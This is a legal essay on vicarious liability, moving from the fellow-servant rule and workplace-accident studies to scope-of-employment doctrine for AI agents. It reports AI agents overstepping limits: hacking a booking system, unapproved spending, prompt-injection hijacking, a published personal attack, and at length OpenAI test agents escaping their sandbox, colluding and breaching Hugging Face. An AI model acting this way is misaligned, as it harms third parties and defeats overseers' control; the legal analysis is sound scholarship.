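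Soyer has argued for the opposite course, replacing the present fault-based rules with strict liability for autonomous ships. Carey's 2023 paper, which is mainly about collisions, sets out Soyer's three reasons. Complex software would make it slow and expensive to divide blame among the companies involved. If a system has learned to act in ways its designer never intended, a court has almost no way to assign fault in the traditional way. The public might also accept unfamiliar ships more readily if victims were sure of compensation. The last reason applies more to people hurt in a collision than to merchants with insured cargo, but both would find fault equally hard to prove.

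Carey's own, more modest suggestion for cargo is that carriers and their customers settle the matter in the bill of lading, since states show little interest in another treaty. The Hague-Visby Rules forbid clauses that reduce a carrier's liability below their minimum, but a carrier may accept more. Customers who distrust a crewless ship could insist that the carrier give up the nautical-fault and latent-defect defences for errors by its software. Carey admits this would be piecemeal. A large exporter could probably obtain such a clause, but a small one would usually have to accept the carrier's standard terms.

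## The fellow-servant rule and what followed its abolition

Under the fellow-servant rule, an employer was not liable to a worker for an injury that a co-worker's negligence had caused. If a careless signalman caused a train crash, an injured passenger could claim damages from the railway, but an injured crew member could not. Nineteenth-century judges presumed that workers had agreed to this in a bargain with their employers, much as some carriers and cargo owners can bargain over who pays for a careless captain.

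Legislators in Britain and the United States later abandoned the rule. Economists have studied what happened to accidents in American industry afterwards, and their studies provide some evidence of how employers and workers behave when the law stops shielding employers from liability.

### A butcher's van and a railway switch

According to *Historical Development of Workmens Compensation* (2021), earlier law did not rule out claims by injured workers, but early workplaces resembled families and probably settled such matters without the courts. Lawyers usually trace the fellow-servant rule to *Priestley v Fowler*, an 1837 English case. A butcher sent his servant out with goods in an overloaded van, which broke down and threw the man to the ground, fracturing his thigh. The servant won £100 at trial, but the Court of Exchequer ruled against him.

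Lord Abinger feared that such liability would reach "to an alarming extent", letting a footman sue his master over a drunken coachman or a chambermaid who put him in a damp bed. Abinger also thought that a servant usually knew the dangers as well as the master did and could refuse the work. In his view, a servant's own caution would protect him better than a right to damages, which might make him less careful.

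The US Supreme Court observed in *Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway Company v. Ross* (1884) that it was unclear who had overloaded the van, so the English judges had asserted the doctrine only indirectly. A Massachusetts case, *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), stated it more fully. Farwell was driving a passenger train when it ran off the track at a switch that another employee, Whitcomb, had allegedly left in the wrong position. A wheel crushed Farwell's right hand. Whitcomb had a long record as a careful worker, so Farwell could not claim that the company had been careless in employing him and had to argue that it was liable for Whitcomb's mistake.

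Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held that it did not, reasoning that respondeat superior protected strangers, whereas a worker's rights depended on the contract of employment. Farwell's contract did not mention accidents, so Shaw had to decide what it implied, and he gave two reasons for leaving the loss with Farwell.

One reason was that a person who takes a job accepts its ordinary risks, including careless colleagues, and the law presumes that "the compensation is adjusted accordingly". Farwell earned two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. The other was that when workers depend on one another, "each is an observer of the conduct of the others" and can report a careless colleague, or leave if the employer does nothing. Shaw believed this would prevent more injuries than allowing claims against the employer.

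Farwell's lawyer objected that people in different departments, far apart, cannot watch one another. Shaw replied that courts could never draw the line between departments. Two blacksmiths at separate fires in one shop may work independently a few feet apart, while ropemakers hundreds of feet apart work on the same cord. He added that the employer had never promised to pay for a colleague's negligence, so the exemption did not rest only on workers' ability to protect themselves.

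He also imagined that one company owned the track and another the trains. An engineer on the trains who was hurt by the track company's switchman might then have a claim, because he had no contract with the track company. But he would have the same ability as Farwell to watch the switchman, so the argument from safety cannot explain why only one of them should recover. Shaw's decision depended on the contract, and therefore on whether wages paid for the risk.

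### Did wages pay for the risk?

If workers demanded higher wages for dangerous jobs, the fellow-servant rule may have done little damage to safety, because employers could save on wages by making their workplaces safer. Chelius explains in *The Control of Industrial Accidents* that if workers know the risks and bargaining costs nothing, a firm spends the same on safety whether it or its workers bear the losses.

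Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, used wage records from 1884 to 1903 to test whether workers earned more for dangerous work. Among men, the extra wages in dangerous industries equaled about 63 percent of the additional income they could expect to lose through accidents in Kansas, 38 percent in Maine, and 220 percent in California. Fishback and Kantor found no wage premium for danger among women in Indianapolis or children in New Jersey, possibly because the risks of their jobs varied less. In coal mining, underground work paid about 14 percent more than surface work of similar skill.

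Shaw was therefore partly right. When new laws later raised accident payments, employers in coal and lumber recovered some of the cost by paying nonunion workers less, which also supports his view. But courts applied his presumption to all workers, including those who received no measurable premium.

A higher wage also does little for workers who lose a hand unless they have saved or bought insurance. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) uses a survey of 7,475 working-class families from around 1918. Only about a tenth of them bought accident insurance. Families saved less in states where the law provided for larger accident payments, which suggests that they had been saving because they could not buy the insurance they wanted.

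Employers paid little after an accident. Across seven investigations in the early 1900s, more than two in five families of men killed at work received nothing from the employer. Counting those families, the average payment was 56 percent of one year's earnings, while the lost wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings. The fellow-servant rule was only one cause, since employers could also argue that the worker had accepted a known risk or had been careless too, and many families could not afford to sue.

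Economists still argue over how well wages reflect danger. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, objects that the theory assumes full employment, but workers often can't refuse a dangerous job because they have no other.

### Could workers watch one another?

Shaw's argument from safety suits a small workshop better than a railway. In *Ross*, a conductor received a telegraphed order to stop his freight train and let a gravel train pass. He did not show the order to his engineer, then fell asleep in the caboose. The engineer, who could not have learned of the order however watchful he was, drove on into a narrow cutting and saw the other train's light when it was about a hundred feet away.

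Justice Field, who wrote the court's opinion, doubted that the rule made workers more careful. He had never known people to be more willing to risk life or limb because they might receive damages, and he thought fear of injury was enough to keep them alert.

The economists William Landes and Richard Posner have defended the rule because it gave workers a reason to report dangerous colleagues. But reporting could be risky. A government researcher who interviewed bereaved families in Pennsylvania learned that witnesses often worked for the same employer and would not testify for fear of losing their jobs. A worker with a complaint about a foreman had similar reasons to keep quiet. The historian Witt, in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, notes that Shaw took little interest in how much workers' ability to prevent accidents varied between workplaces.

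### How the rule gave way

Courts narrowed the rule before legislators abolished it. An employer had to provide suitable equipment and choose its staff with care, much as a sea carrier has to provide a seaworthy ship. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court also held that a conductor in charge of a train represented the company, so his negligence counted as the company's. The Court abandoned this view of conductors fifteen years later, but judges continued to treat some supervisors as the employer's representatives.

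State legislatures then passed employers' liability laws, which limited the employer's defences but still required the worker to prove negligence. Congress did the same for interstate railways in 1906. The Supreme Court struck that law down, and Congress replaced it with the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908, which is still in force. Under the Act, a railway is liable to its workers for their colleagues' negligence, and a worker's own carelessness reduces the damages but does not bar the claim. Britain abolished the fellow-servant rule in 1948.

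American states went further and adopted workers' compensation, under which the employer pays for injuries at work regardless of fault. Forty-three states did so between 1911 and 1921, and by 1948 every state had. In return, workers gave up the right to sue their employers (Leeth, 2012, *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*).

The states capped these payments, so employers lost their complete protection against some claims but gained partial protection against all of them. New Jersey's law of 1911 gave a widow with two children 45 percent of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks, and no more than $3,000 in total, plus funeral expenses. If he had earned average pay, this came to about two and a half years' wages. Most families had previously received far less, but the payments still fell far short of their losses.

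### What happened to accidents

Many reformers expected employers to prevent more accidents once they had to pay for them. Fishback and Kantor review the studies by Chelius, Buffum and Fishback that tested this on the early laws. Moore and Viscusi (1989) examined workers' compensation with much later data.

| Study | Coverage | Legal change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelius | Machinery deaths in 26 states, 1900–1940 | Employers' liability laws and workers' compensation | Deaths fell under both |
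| Buffum | Interstate railways | Federal limits on employers' defences | Accidents fell |
| Fishback | Coal mining in 23 states, 1903–1930 | Employers' liability laws | Deaths rose 20% |
| Fishback | The same mines | Workers' compensation | Deaths rose 28% |
| Moore and Viscusi | US workers, 1982 | Workers' compensation | Without it, deaths would be over 20% higher |

Chelius counted deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87 percent of which happened in workplaces, and controlled for differences in state safety regulation. His measure was rough because he divided deaths by the size of the labour force, which does not show how many people worked near dangerous machines or for how long. When Buffum reanalysed the data with more controls, some versions showed a smaller fall that he could not distinguish from no effect.

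The coal figures are more reliable because federal agencies recorded how many miners worked and for how long. Fishback also controlled for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines and strikes. A 20 percent increase meant one more death a year for every 965 miners. Using a slightly different sample, Buffum found that deaths rose 25 percent under employers' liability laws and 19 percent under workers' compensation.

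Moore and Viscusi combined a household survey with new federal records of deaths at work. Every state had a compensation law by 1982, so their estimate of what would happen without such laws must rely on differences in the benefits they paid. The evidence on less serious injuries suggests the opposite effect. In data from 2,627 factories in 13 states in 1967, Chelius found more injuries where benefits were higher. Some of the increase in such studies may come from workers reporting injuries they would otherwise not have reported.

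The employers' liability laws are the closest test of removing employers' legal protection, because they limited the defences and changed little else. Even so, their results conflict, with fewer deaths from machinery but more in coal mines.

### Why mines differed from factories

Fishback and Kantor suggest that the difference depended on who could prevent an accident cheaply. A manufacturer could put guards over blades and gears, and a foreman could visit sixty men in two hours. The same round took a day in a mine, where the roof above each miner kept changing. The miner could judge far more easily than the company when his roof needed another prop.

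Miners were paid by the ton, so time spent setting roof props reduced their earnings. Under the old law, a miner hurt in a roof fall could expect little or no compensation, because the company would blame his own carelessness. Once compensation was assured, miners had more reason to risk working faster. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss.

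Money could make miners less careful even when carelessness could kill them, because only one mine accident in every fifty to a hundred was fatal. A miner who put off setting a prop was mostly risking bruises or a broken limb, though some who took that chance were killed. Justice Field would have doubted that money could have this effect.

Companies responded to the new laws. The Stonega company in Virginia, for example, expanded its safety training and first-aid teams. But preventing roof falls would have required many more supervisors, and paying claims seems to have been cheaper. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a study of modern mines, gives some idea of the trade-off. In the second year after a mining disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by 18 to 80 percent, but productivity fell by 11 percent. The lost output was worth about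 two and a half times the gain in safety.

Insurance also affects how much an employer gains from taking care. If a firm's premium depends only on the industry average, preventing an accident saves money for the insurer but not for the firm. Early insurers adjusted premiums for individual firms, though not very accurately. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* predicts that higher benefits will increase injuries less at firms, typically large ones, whose premiums closely follow their own records. Moore and Viscusi likewise conclude that the incentive from premiums outweighed moral hazard in their data.

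Firms can weaken that incentive by misleading the insurer. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) found evidence that many American employers misclassify dangerous jobs as safer ones to reduce their premiums. But poorly adjusted premiums probably do not explain the coal results, because insurers inspected mines or reviewed their accident records and charged safer mines less.

### When the careless colleague is a machine

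Suppose an AI agent directing forklifts in a warehouse sends one into a human worker. In an American state, workers' compensation would normally cover the injury whether the AI agent was legally a tool or an employee, and the worker would not have to prove that anyone was negligent. The worker could not sue the employer for more, but could usually sue the maker of a defective machine.

The history matters more for people outside the firm, such as a pedestrian hit by a van that an AI agent was driving. Neither of Shaw's arguments would justify shielding the firm in that case. The pedestrian receives no wage for accepting the risk, and cannot inspect the software or report it to a manager. Other AI agents could monitor the one driving, but only if a developer or deployer sets them up to, and a firm that never pays for accidents has less reason to do that.

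The increase in coal deaths is also weaker evidence for shielding principals when the agent is a machine. Miners were both the victims and the people best placed to prevent accidents, so compensation changed how they worked. An AI agent receives no compensation when it causes a crash, and making its principal liable does not lead it to drive faster. Moral hazard could still affect the people it deals with. Pedestrians still have reason to avoid injury, but a customer who expects a refund for every mistaken purchase may stop checking what the AI agent is about to buy.

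It is harder to predict how much liability would improve safety. A developer that corrects a fault in a model can correct it in every copy. Other errors may depend on local conditions that only a person watching closely would notice. For those errors, a deployer might do what the mine owners did and pay the claims because supervision costs more. The early studies cannot show which kind of error will be more common. They also concern employers who owned the machines and could fit safety guards themselves, whereas a firm that deploys an AI agent often cannot alter the underlying model.

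## Acts outside the scope of employment

The fellow-servant rule is gone, but employers still have another protection from the same decade. If an employee hurts someone while acting outside the scope of employment, for instance on a personal errand, the victim can sue the employee but not the firm.

Judges developed the scope-of-employment limit for human employees, who sometimes act for personal reasons, such as an errand, a friendship or a grudge. An AI agent has no private life, but it can still do things its owner never wanted, which leaves open whether the owner should be liable for them.

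### Detours and frolics

In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a horse and cart knocked Joel down and broke his leg as he crossed a street in the City of London. Morison, who owned the cart, brought evidence that it was supposed to be working elsewhere that day. His lawyer suggested that the servants might have driven out of their way for their own reasons.

Baron Parke told the jury that Morison was liable if his servants had made a detour to call on a friend while on his business, but not if the driver had gone on "a frolic of his own, without being at all on his master's business". The jury awarded Joel £30.

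A detour and a frolic differ in degree. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of the way for a sandwich is on a detour, and the firm still pays if the van hits someone. A driver who finishes early and takes the van to the coast is on a frolic. In cases between these, courts consider how far the driver strayed, for how long, and whether the driver had started back.

An employer can't narrow the scope of a job simply by forbidding certain ways of doing it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had instructed its drivers on printed cards not to race or obstruct other buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival bus anyway, and the rival bus overturned. The company was liable because the driver was doing his job, although in a forbidden way. But when a conductor drove a bus and injured someone, the same company was not liable in *Beard v London General Omnibus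 Company* (1900), because driving was not part of a conductor's job.

### The payroll leak

American and English courts now word the limit differently. Under section 7.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, employees act within the scope of employment when they do work the employer assigned or engage in a course of conduct subject to the employer's control. An independent course of conduct is outside the scope if the employee does not intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. Because of the word "any", an employee who acts partly for the employer is still within the scope. For example, a salesman who lies to a customer mainly to earn a commission is within the scope because he is also making a sale for the firm.

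Under English law, an employer is liable for an employee's wrong if it is so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that a court can fairly treat it as done in the ordinary course of employment.

The UK Supreme Court applied this test in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain, resented a disciplinary warning. When the company gave him its payroll data to pass to outside auditors, he sent it to them but kept a copy. He later posted the details of almost 100,000 employees online and sent them to newspapers. More than 9,000 of those employees sued Morrisons.

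Two lower courts held the company liable, reasoning that Skelton had received the data as part of his job and that an unbroken chain of events connected its receipt to the leak. The Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Reed held that publishing the data was not part of what Skelton was employed to do, and that an employer is not liable merely because a job gives an employee the opportunity to commit a wrong. He also considered it relevant that Skelton was pursuing a vendetta against Morrisons rather than trying, however misguidedly, to further its business.

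The same company had lost *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets* four years earlier, in 2016. An attendant at one of its petrol stations verbally abused a customer, followed him to his car, ordered him never to come back and beat him. The attendant's job was to deal with customers, and the court treated the assault as a gross abuse of his position.

### What the limit is for

These cases are easier to reconcile if the limit is meant to spare a business liability for harm it neither causes nor can prevent. Somebody had to send the payroll data to the auditors, and the trial judge found that Morrisons' own security failings had not caused the leak. Even if the company had been made to pay, it could have done little to prevent another such leak.

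Judge Henry Friendly relied on a similar idea in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968). A coastguard sailor came back drunk to his ship, which was in a floating dry dock for repairs. For no known reason he turned some wheels on the dock wall, which let in water, and the ship slid off its supports and damaged the dock. The sailor can hardly have meant to serve the government, but Friendly still held it liable. He thought an enterprise should pay for accidents that are characteristic of its activities, and quartering a crew at a dock exposes the dock to the risk of crew members coming back drunk. He would have excused the government if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because any customer might do that.

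The outcome depends on what the employee was trying to do under the Restatement's test, and on what risks the business brought with it under Friendly's. The two tests usually lead to the same result for human employees, because people who pursue private purposes tend to create risks that have little to do with their employer. For AI agents, the tests can lead to different results.

### An employee with no private life

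The Restatement currently treats a computer program as a tool, so a court following it would not ask whether an AI agent acted outside the scope of employment. That question would matter only if courts or legislators started to treat AI agents as legal agents, or applied the scope limit by analogy, as several writers now propose.

An AI agent has no commute, lunch hour or personal errands, so it is never off duty. If an act is outside the scope of employment only if the agent does it for a purpose of its own, perhaps nothing an AI agent does could be outside the scope.

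*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI agents already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users. An agent works on a task as it understands it and adds subgoals along the way. Its goals come from its training, its standing instructions, the user's request and its accumulated memories, and no human fully controls or observes the mixture.

Even if that is right, these purposes have a different origin from Skelton's. Morrisons played no part in making him vindictive. A developer chooses how to train a model, a deployer chooses its standing instructions and tools, and a user sets the task. Any unwanted goal that results is usually a by-product of something one of them did for business reasons.

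The closest match for a human frolic may be an AI agent that an outsider hijacks, for instance by planting instructions on a web page the agent reads. The agent then serves the outsider's purposes. But some deployers could have prevented the hijacking by limiting what the agent could do after reading untrusted pages, so they have a weaker excuse than someone whose locked van was stolen.

### Instructions, goals and access

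A court could define an AI agent's scope by the instructions its principal gave, the goal the principal assigned, or the access and tools the principal granted. The choice affects who pays for the harm the agent causes. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) mentions an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The alleged hacking was not part of his instructions, but it served the goal he had assigned.

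The scope of employment is narrowest when it is defined by the principal's instructions. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes the clearest case, in which an agent harms a third party while following its instructions exactly, and the principal is vicariously liable. It also notes that even detailed instructions need interpreting, so an agent may not act as its principal expected. People hire agents, human or artificial, largely to avoid spelling everything out. If the scope ended where the instructions did, principals who gave the vaguest instructions would have the best defence, and any principal could limit their liability by telling the agent to break no laws, much as the bus company in *Limpus* tried to do with its printed cards.

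Desai and Riedl describe a related danger in contract law. If the law favoured principals in every respect, they could keep the profitable deals their agents made and back out of the bad ones. A firm whose AI agent finds shortcuts would likewise keep the savings from those that worked and deny responsibility for any that hurt somebody.

The assigned goal is closer to the Restatement's test, since an agent that harms someone while pursuing its principal's goal is serving its principal's purpose. If scope depends on the assigned goal, the Australian would be liable for the hacked booking. But it is hard to decide how broadly to state the goal. "Get me into Tuesday's class" covers less than "keep me fit", and almost anything a company's AI agent does could serve the goal of making money.

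Access is the easiest to prove, because permissions are usually on record. A principal would answer for whatever the agent did with the accounts, money and software it had received. This goes too far for human employees. In *Morrisons*, Skelton used access that the company had given him, but the court excused the company largely because he used it for a private end. When an agent has no private ends, there is a stronger case for making the person who grants access responsible for its use.

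A weakness of this approach is that the worst conduct may fall outside the scope, because an agent that breaks into a system is using access nobody granted. A court could avoid this by including in the scope everything the agent could reach with what its principal supplied.

| What the AI agent does | Scope as instructions | Scope as goal | Scope as access granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds, against orders, to finish deliveries on time | Outside | Inside | Inside |
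| Hacks a booking system to get its owner a place | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Posts a payroll file online when told only to send it to the auditors | Outside | Outside | Inside |

Roman law combined two of these ideas. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that a master could give a slave a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for deals the slave made on his direct orders, but liable only up to the fund's value for deals the slave made while managing it. These rules covered commercial dealings, where the other party could ask about the fund beforehand, whereas a stranger injured by an AI agent has no such chance.

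### Drift as a frolic

*Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) is the most developed attempt to apply the idea of a frolic to AI. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people who act together have interlocking plans: each intends to reach the goal partly through what the other does, and each adjusts as the other acts. Yao argues that AI systems imitate this sharing of plans well enough that users relax their supervision, and that harm follows when the imitation fails, but does not claim that the systems really share plans with people. Yao concludes that courts should identify the step at which the AI agent departed from the undertaking its user had authorised.

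The framework separates three kinds of interaction:

- In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings applies.
- In collaborative planning, the person and the AI system divide the work. Either the person sets a goal and the AI agent chooses how to reach it, or the AI system gives advice and the person carries it out. Yao compares the former to hiring an independent contractor and the latter to a professional relying on a consultant.
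- In autonomous drift, the AI agent changes its own goals or starts taking steps that connect to nothing the user asked for, without checking first. Yao calls this a "computational frolic". The user's vicarious liability ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for designing a product that could wander off in this way.

A court would classify a case by examining the step that caused the harm. It would use the interaction log to establish whether a person had set an overall objective and whether a chain of subgoals led from that objective to the harmful step. It would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions and whether the agent took a high-risk action without asking for confirmation. If the step was a means to the user's objective, the case is one of collaborative planning, even if nobody authorised that means. It is drift only if the agent substituted another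 objective.

One of Yao's examples shows how much this excludes from drift. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He had not approved any such deal, but the sponsorship was a way of getting him to Davos, so the agent was not on a frolic. Yao would hold him responsible only if he had controlled or knowingly approved the means. Otherwise, Yao would place responsibility on the companies that let the agent make such commitments without capping its spending or requiring it to ask for approval.

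Yao's main example of drift is a chatbot companion that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm, a scenario based on lawsuits against Character Technologies. Calling this a frolic makes little difference, because the user is the victim and nobody was trying to hold the user liable.

A harder case is an agent that drifts into harming a stranger. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had let it find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog, and did not review the post. Yao says the agent was moving towards drift when it wrote the attack, but does not release the operator from liability. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy he knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs, so the framework protects owners less than the word "frolic"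 suggests.

### Would this excuse misalignment?

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its principals intend, within the limits set by law and other people's interests. Drift, as Yao defines it, is a failure of alignment. A rule that releases the owner whenever the agent drifts would therefore excuse owners for the failures that alignment work is meant to prevent. It would also, perversely, hold owners liable when their agents strayed a little but not when they strayed far enough.

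*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) objects that respondeat superior depends on the employer's ability to control the employee, and an employer has less control over an AI agent that adapts and decides for itself. Organisations could then profit from an AI agent's autonomy but evade liability by pointing to its independence. Mukherjee and Chang likewise warn that users, deployers and developers can all use autonomy to avoid liability, because it obscures the foresight and intent that courts look for. The developer might also argue that its customer used the system for a purpose it wasn't designed for, such as financial forecasting with a tool made for drafting contracts.

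Yao replies that when the user's responsibility ends, liability passes to the developer and is strict. This argument is strong when the user is a private person. Someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant can't retrain the model or inspect its goals, so they have almost no part in causing harm from drift and almost no way to prevent it. The developer can fix the fault in every copy. Excusing the user may even strengthen the developer's incentive to prevent harm, because victims can then seek compensation only from the developer.

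The reply is weaker for companies that deploy AI agents. A delivery firm may not be able to alter the model, but it can restrict the agent's permissions, monitor its work and switch it off. The firm would gain less from these precautions if drift released it from vicarious liability. It could still be liable under the negligence rule that Kolt describes, but the victim would have to prove that it chose or supervised the agent carelessly.

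All of this also depends on the developer paying. It may be insolvent or hard to identify, particularly if the agent runs on a model that anyone can download and modify, and Yao accepts that insurance or compensation funds would have to cover such cases. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove negligence against the developer as well.

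Another problem is that the company most likely to be sued often controls the logs. Yao would count missing or selectively kept logs against whoever was responsible for keeping them. Without some such rule, an owner could claim a frolic while holding the only evidence against that claim.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must attack software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to public products because it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet.

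Some tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks got around the restrictions, exchanged messages they were not supposed to be able to send, and looked for answers elsewhere, guessing that Hugging Face might hold some. The intrusion lasted several days, and the messages show that the agents divided the work. A few refused to take part, and one reasoned that the group's conduct was "clearly unethical".

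Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the intruders had altered the models and datasets it offers the public. It had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later added that its agents had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset and had taken control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

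Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of this work, and the court treated the agents like employees. A human employee who did the same things would have committed a wrong, so the dispute would be about whether the agents acted within the scope of their employment.

If the instructions define the scope of employment, OpenAI is not vicariously liable, because the agents had orders to attack test software and nothing else. One agent reasoned that the task was to exploit the target, "not external HF" (Hugging Face), before another agent told it to go ahead. Hugging Face could answer that OpenAI had assigned the agents to break into computers, and that they did this work in the wrong place. *Limpus* supports that answer, but it also rejects the premise that instructions define the scope.

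If the goal defines the scope, OpenAI is probably liable. The agents broke in to get answers to the exercises OpenAI had set, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed in their messages during the incident came from the 198 that no model had solved. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also distinguished the agents' objective, which stayed the same, from their methods, which went beyond what OpenAI had anticipated in its testing framework.

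OpenAI could object that it wanted to measure ability, which stolen answers prevent, and it describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. But the test under section 7.07 is what the employee intends, and an employee who cheats to meet a sales target is trying to meet it, however little the employer benefits. Some agents already had the answer they needed and kept going because they wrongly believed the test would also check their method. Employers are normally liable for that kind of misplaced zeal.

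The goal gives OpenAI a better argument about agents that lost sight of their exercises. One agent observed that the exploit challenge had been the original task and "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Some of these agents were gathering access and credentials for the group rather than solving anything themselves. A court might call this a frolic, but it might also call it a detour, since whatever the group gathered could help its members finish their tasks. Telling the two apart would require going through the records of individual agents. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to a complaint summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

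Judging scope by the agents' access gives opposite answers depending on how access is defined. OpenAI never meant to connect the agents to the internet, let alone to Hugging Face, so the intrusion was outside the access it had granted. But OpenAI supplied the models, the computing power and the internal network through which the agents got out. If access means whatever the agents could reach using those resources, the company is liable.

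| Scope defined by | How it applies to the intrusion | Is OpenAI vicariously liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | OpenAI told the agents to attack test software, not another company | No |
| Goal | The agents wanted answers to OpenAI's exercises | Yes, except perhaps for agents that had abandoned their tasks |
| Access OpenAI meant to grant | The agents were to stay off the internet | No |
| Access OpenAI's resources made possible | The agents used OpenAI's models, computers and network | Yes |

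Under Yao's classification, most of the intrusion would count as collaborative planning, because a chain of subgoals connected it to the assigned task. Responsibility would fall on whoever built and deployed agents with too few constraints. The actions of agents that had adopted new objectives would count as drift, and responsibility would pass from the user to the developer. OpenAI was the user, deployer and developer, so on Yao's reasoning it can't shift responsibility to anyone else.

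The drift cases could still fail in court. American product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute products, but the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. Product liability also mostly covers injury and damage to property, whereas Hugging Face mainly lost time and money. If a court accepted that the agent was on a frolic but found that no one had put a product on the market, no one would bear the liability that was meant to move to the developer. A framework built for users and their suppliers needs a separate rule for developers testing their own models, and the simplest is that a developer can't use frolic as a defense when it trained and ran the AI agent itself.

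Such a rule would fit the purpose of the limit. OpenAI created the risk by setting models to practise hacking with reduced safeguards, and an escape is a characteristic danger of that activity in Friendly's sense. OpenAI could also have done more to prevent the harm. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn how significant this was. OpenAI also did not run its existing monitors, which read models' reasoning, on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring need not have spoiled the measurement, since it observes a model without making it less capable.

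OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. That is a good defence against the charge that it chose its barriers carelessly, but it does little to show that the agents acted outside the scope of their employment.

The lawsuits that followed focus on OpenAI's own conduct. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued in September 2026 for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. In its complaint, the group asserts that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and cites a California statute that stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The group seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

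California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and had told officials of more than 80 losses of control during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, which illustrates the difficulty of obtaining logs in practice. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one.

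If Hugging Face sued for its costs, it could use the same evidence to argue that OpenAI had been negligent. It would need to win the argument about scope only if the court found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

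## Independent contractors and AI agents supplied by others

OpenAI trained and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it had no supplier to blame. Many businesses, however, rent their AI agents. If a rented agent harms a stranger, the business may argue that it only hired an independent contractor, and clients are usually not liable for a contractor's negligence.

The rule makes sense for a homeowner who hires a roofer. The roofer decides where to put the ladder and how to get the old tiles down, and few homeowners could give him useful instructions. He also runs his own business, so he can insure against accidents and spread the premium across his customers. If he carelessly drops a tile on a passer-by, he is the person to sue. But if he has no insurance and no savings, the passer-by may recover nothing, and the homeowner may have hired him because he was cheap.

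### The control test

American courts distinguish employees from contractors mainly by who has the right to control how the work is done. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an agent counts as an employee if the principal has the right to direct the "manner and means" of the work. The principal need not use that right, so an airline's pilots are its employees even though no manager supervises them in the cockpit.

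Someone can also be an agent without being an employee. A lawyer who negotiates a settlement acts for the client but decides how to argue. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026) cites a federal appeals court that contrasted the "minimal level of control" needed for agency with the much more intrusive right of control that makes an agent an employee. A client may therefore control a supplier enough to make it an agent, but too little to be liable for its accidents. Calling the supplier an "independent contractor" in the contract does not settle its status, which under the Restatement depends on the facts.

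English courts ask whether the wrongdoer was an employee or in a relationship akin to employment. The UK Supreme Court considered the limits of this test in *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020). Barclays had sent job applicants, many of them teenage girls, to a doctor named Gordon Bates for medical examinations, and 126 people later alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. Bates had died in 2009 and his estate had already gone to his heirs, so the claimants sued the bank, as Lewis Silkin's *Employer not liable for sexual assaults committed by independent contractor* explains.

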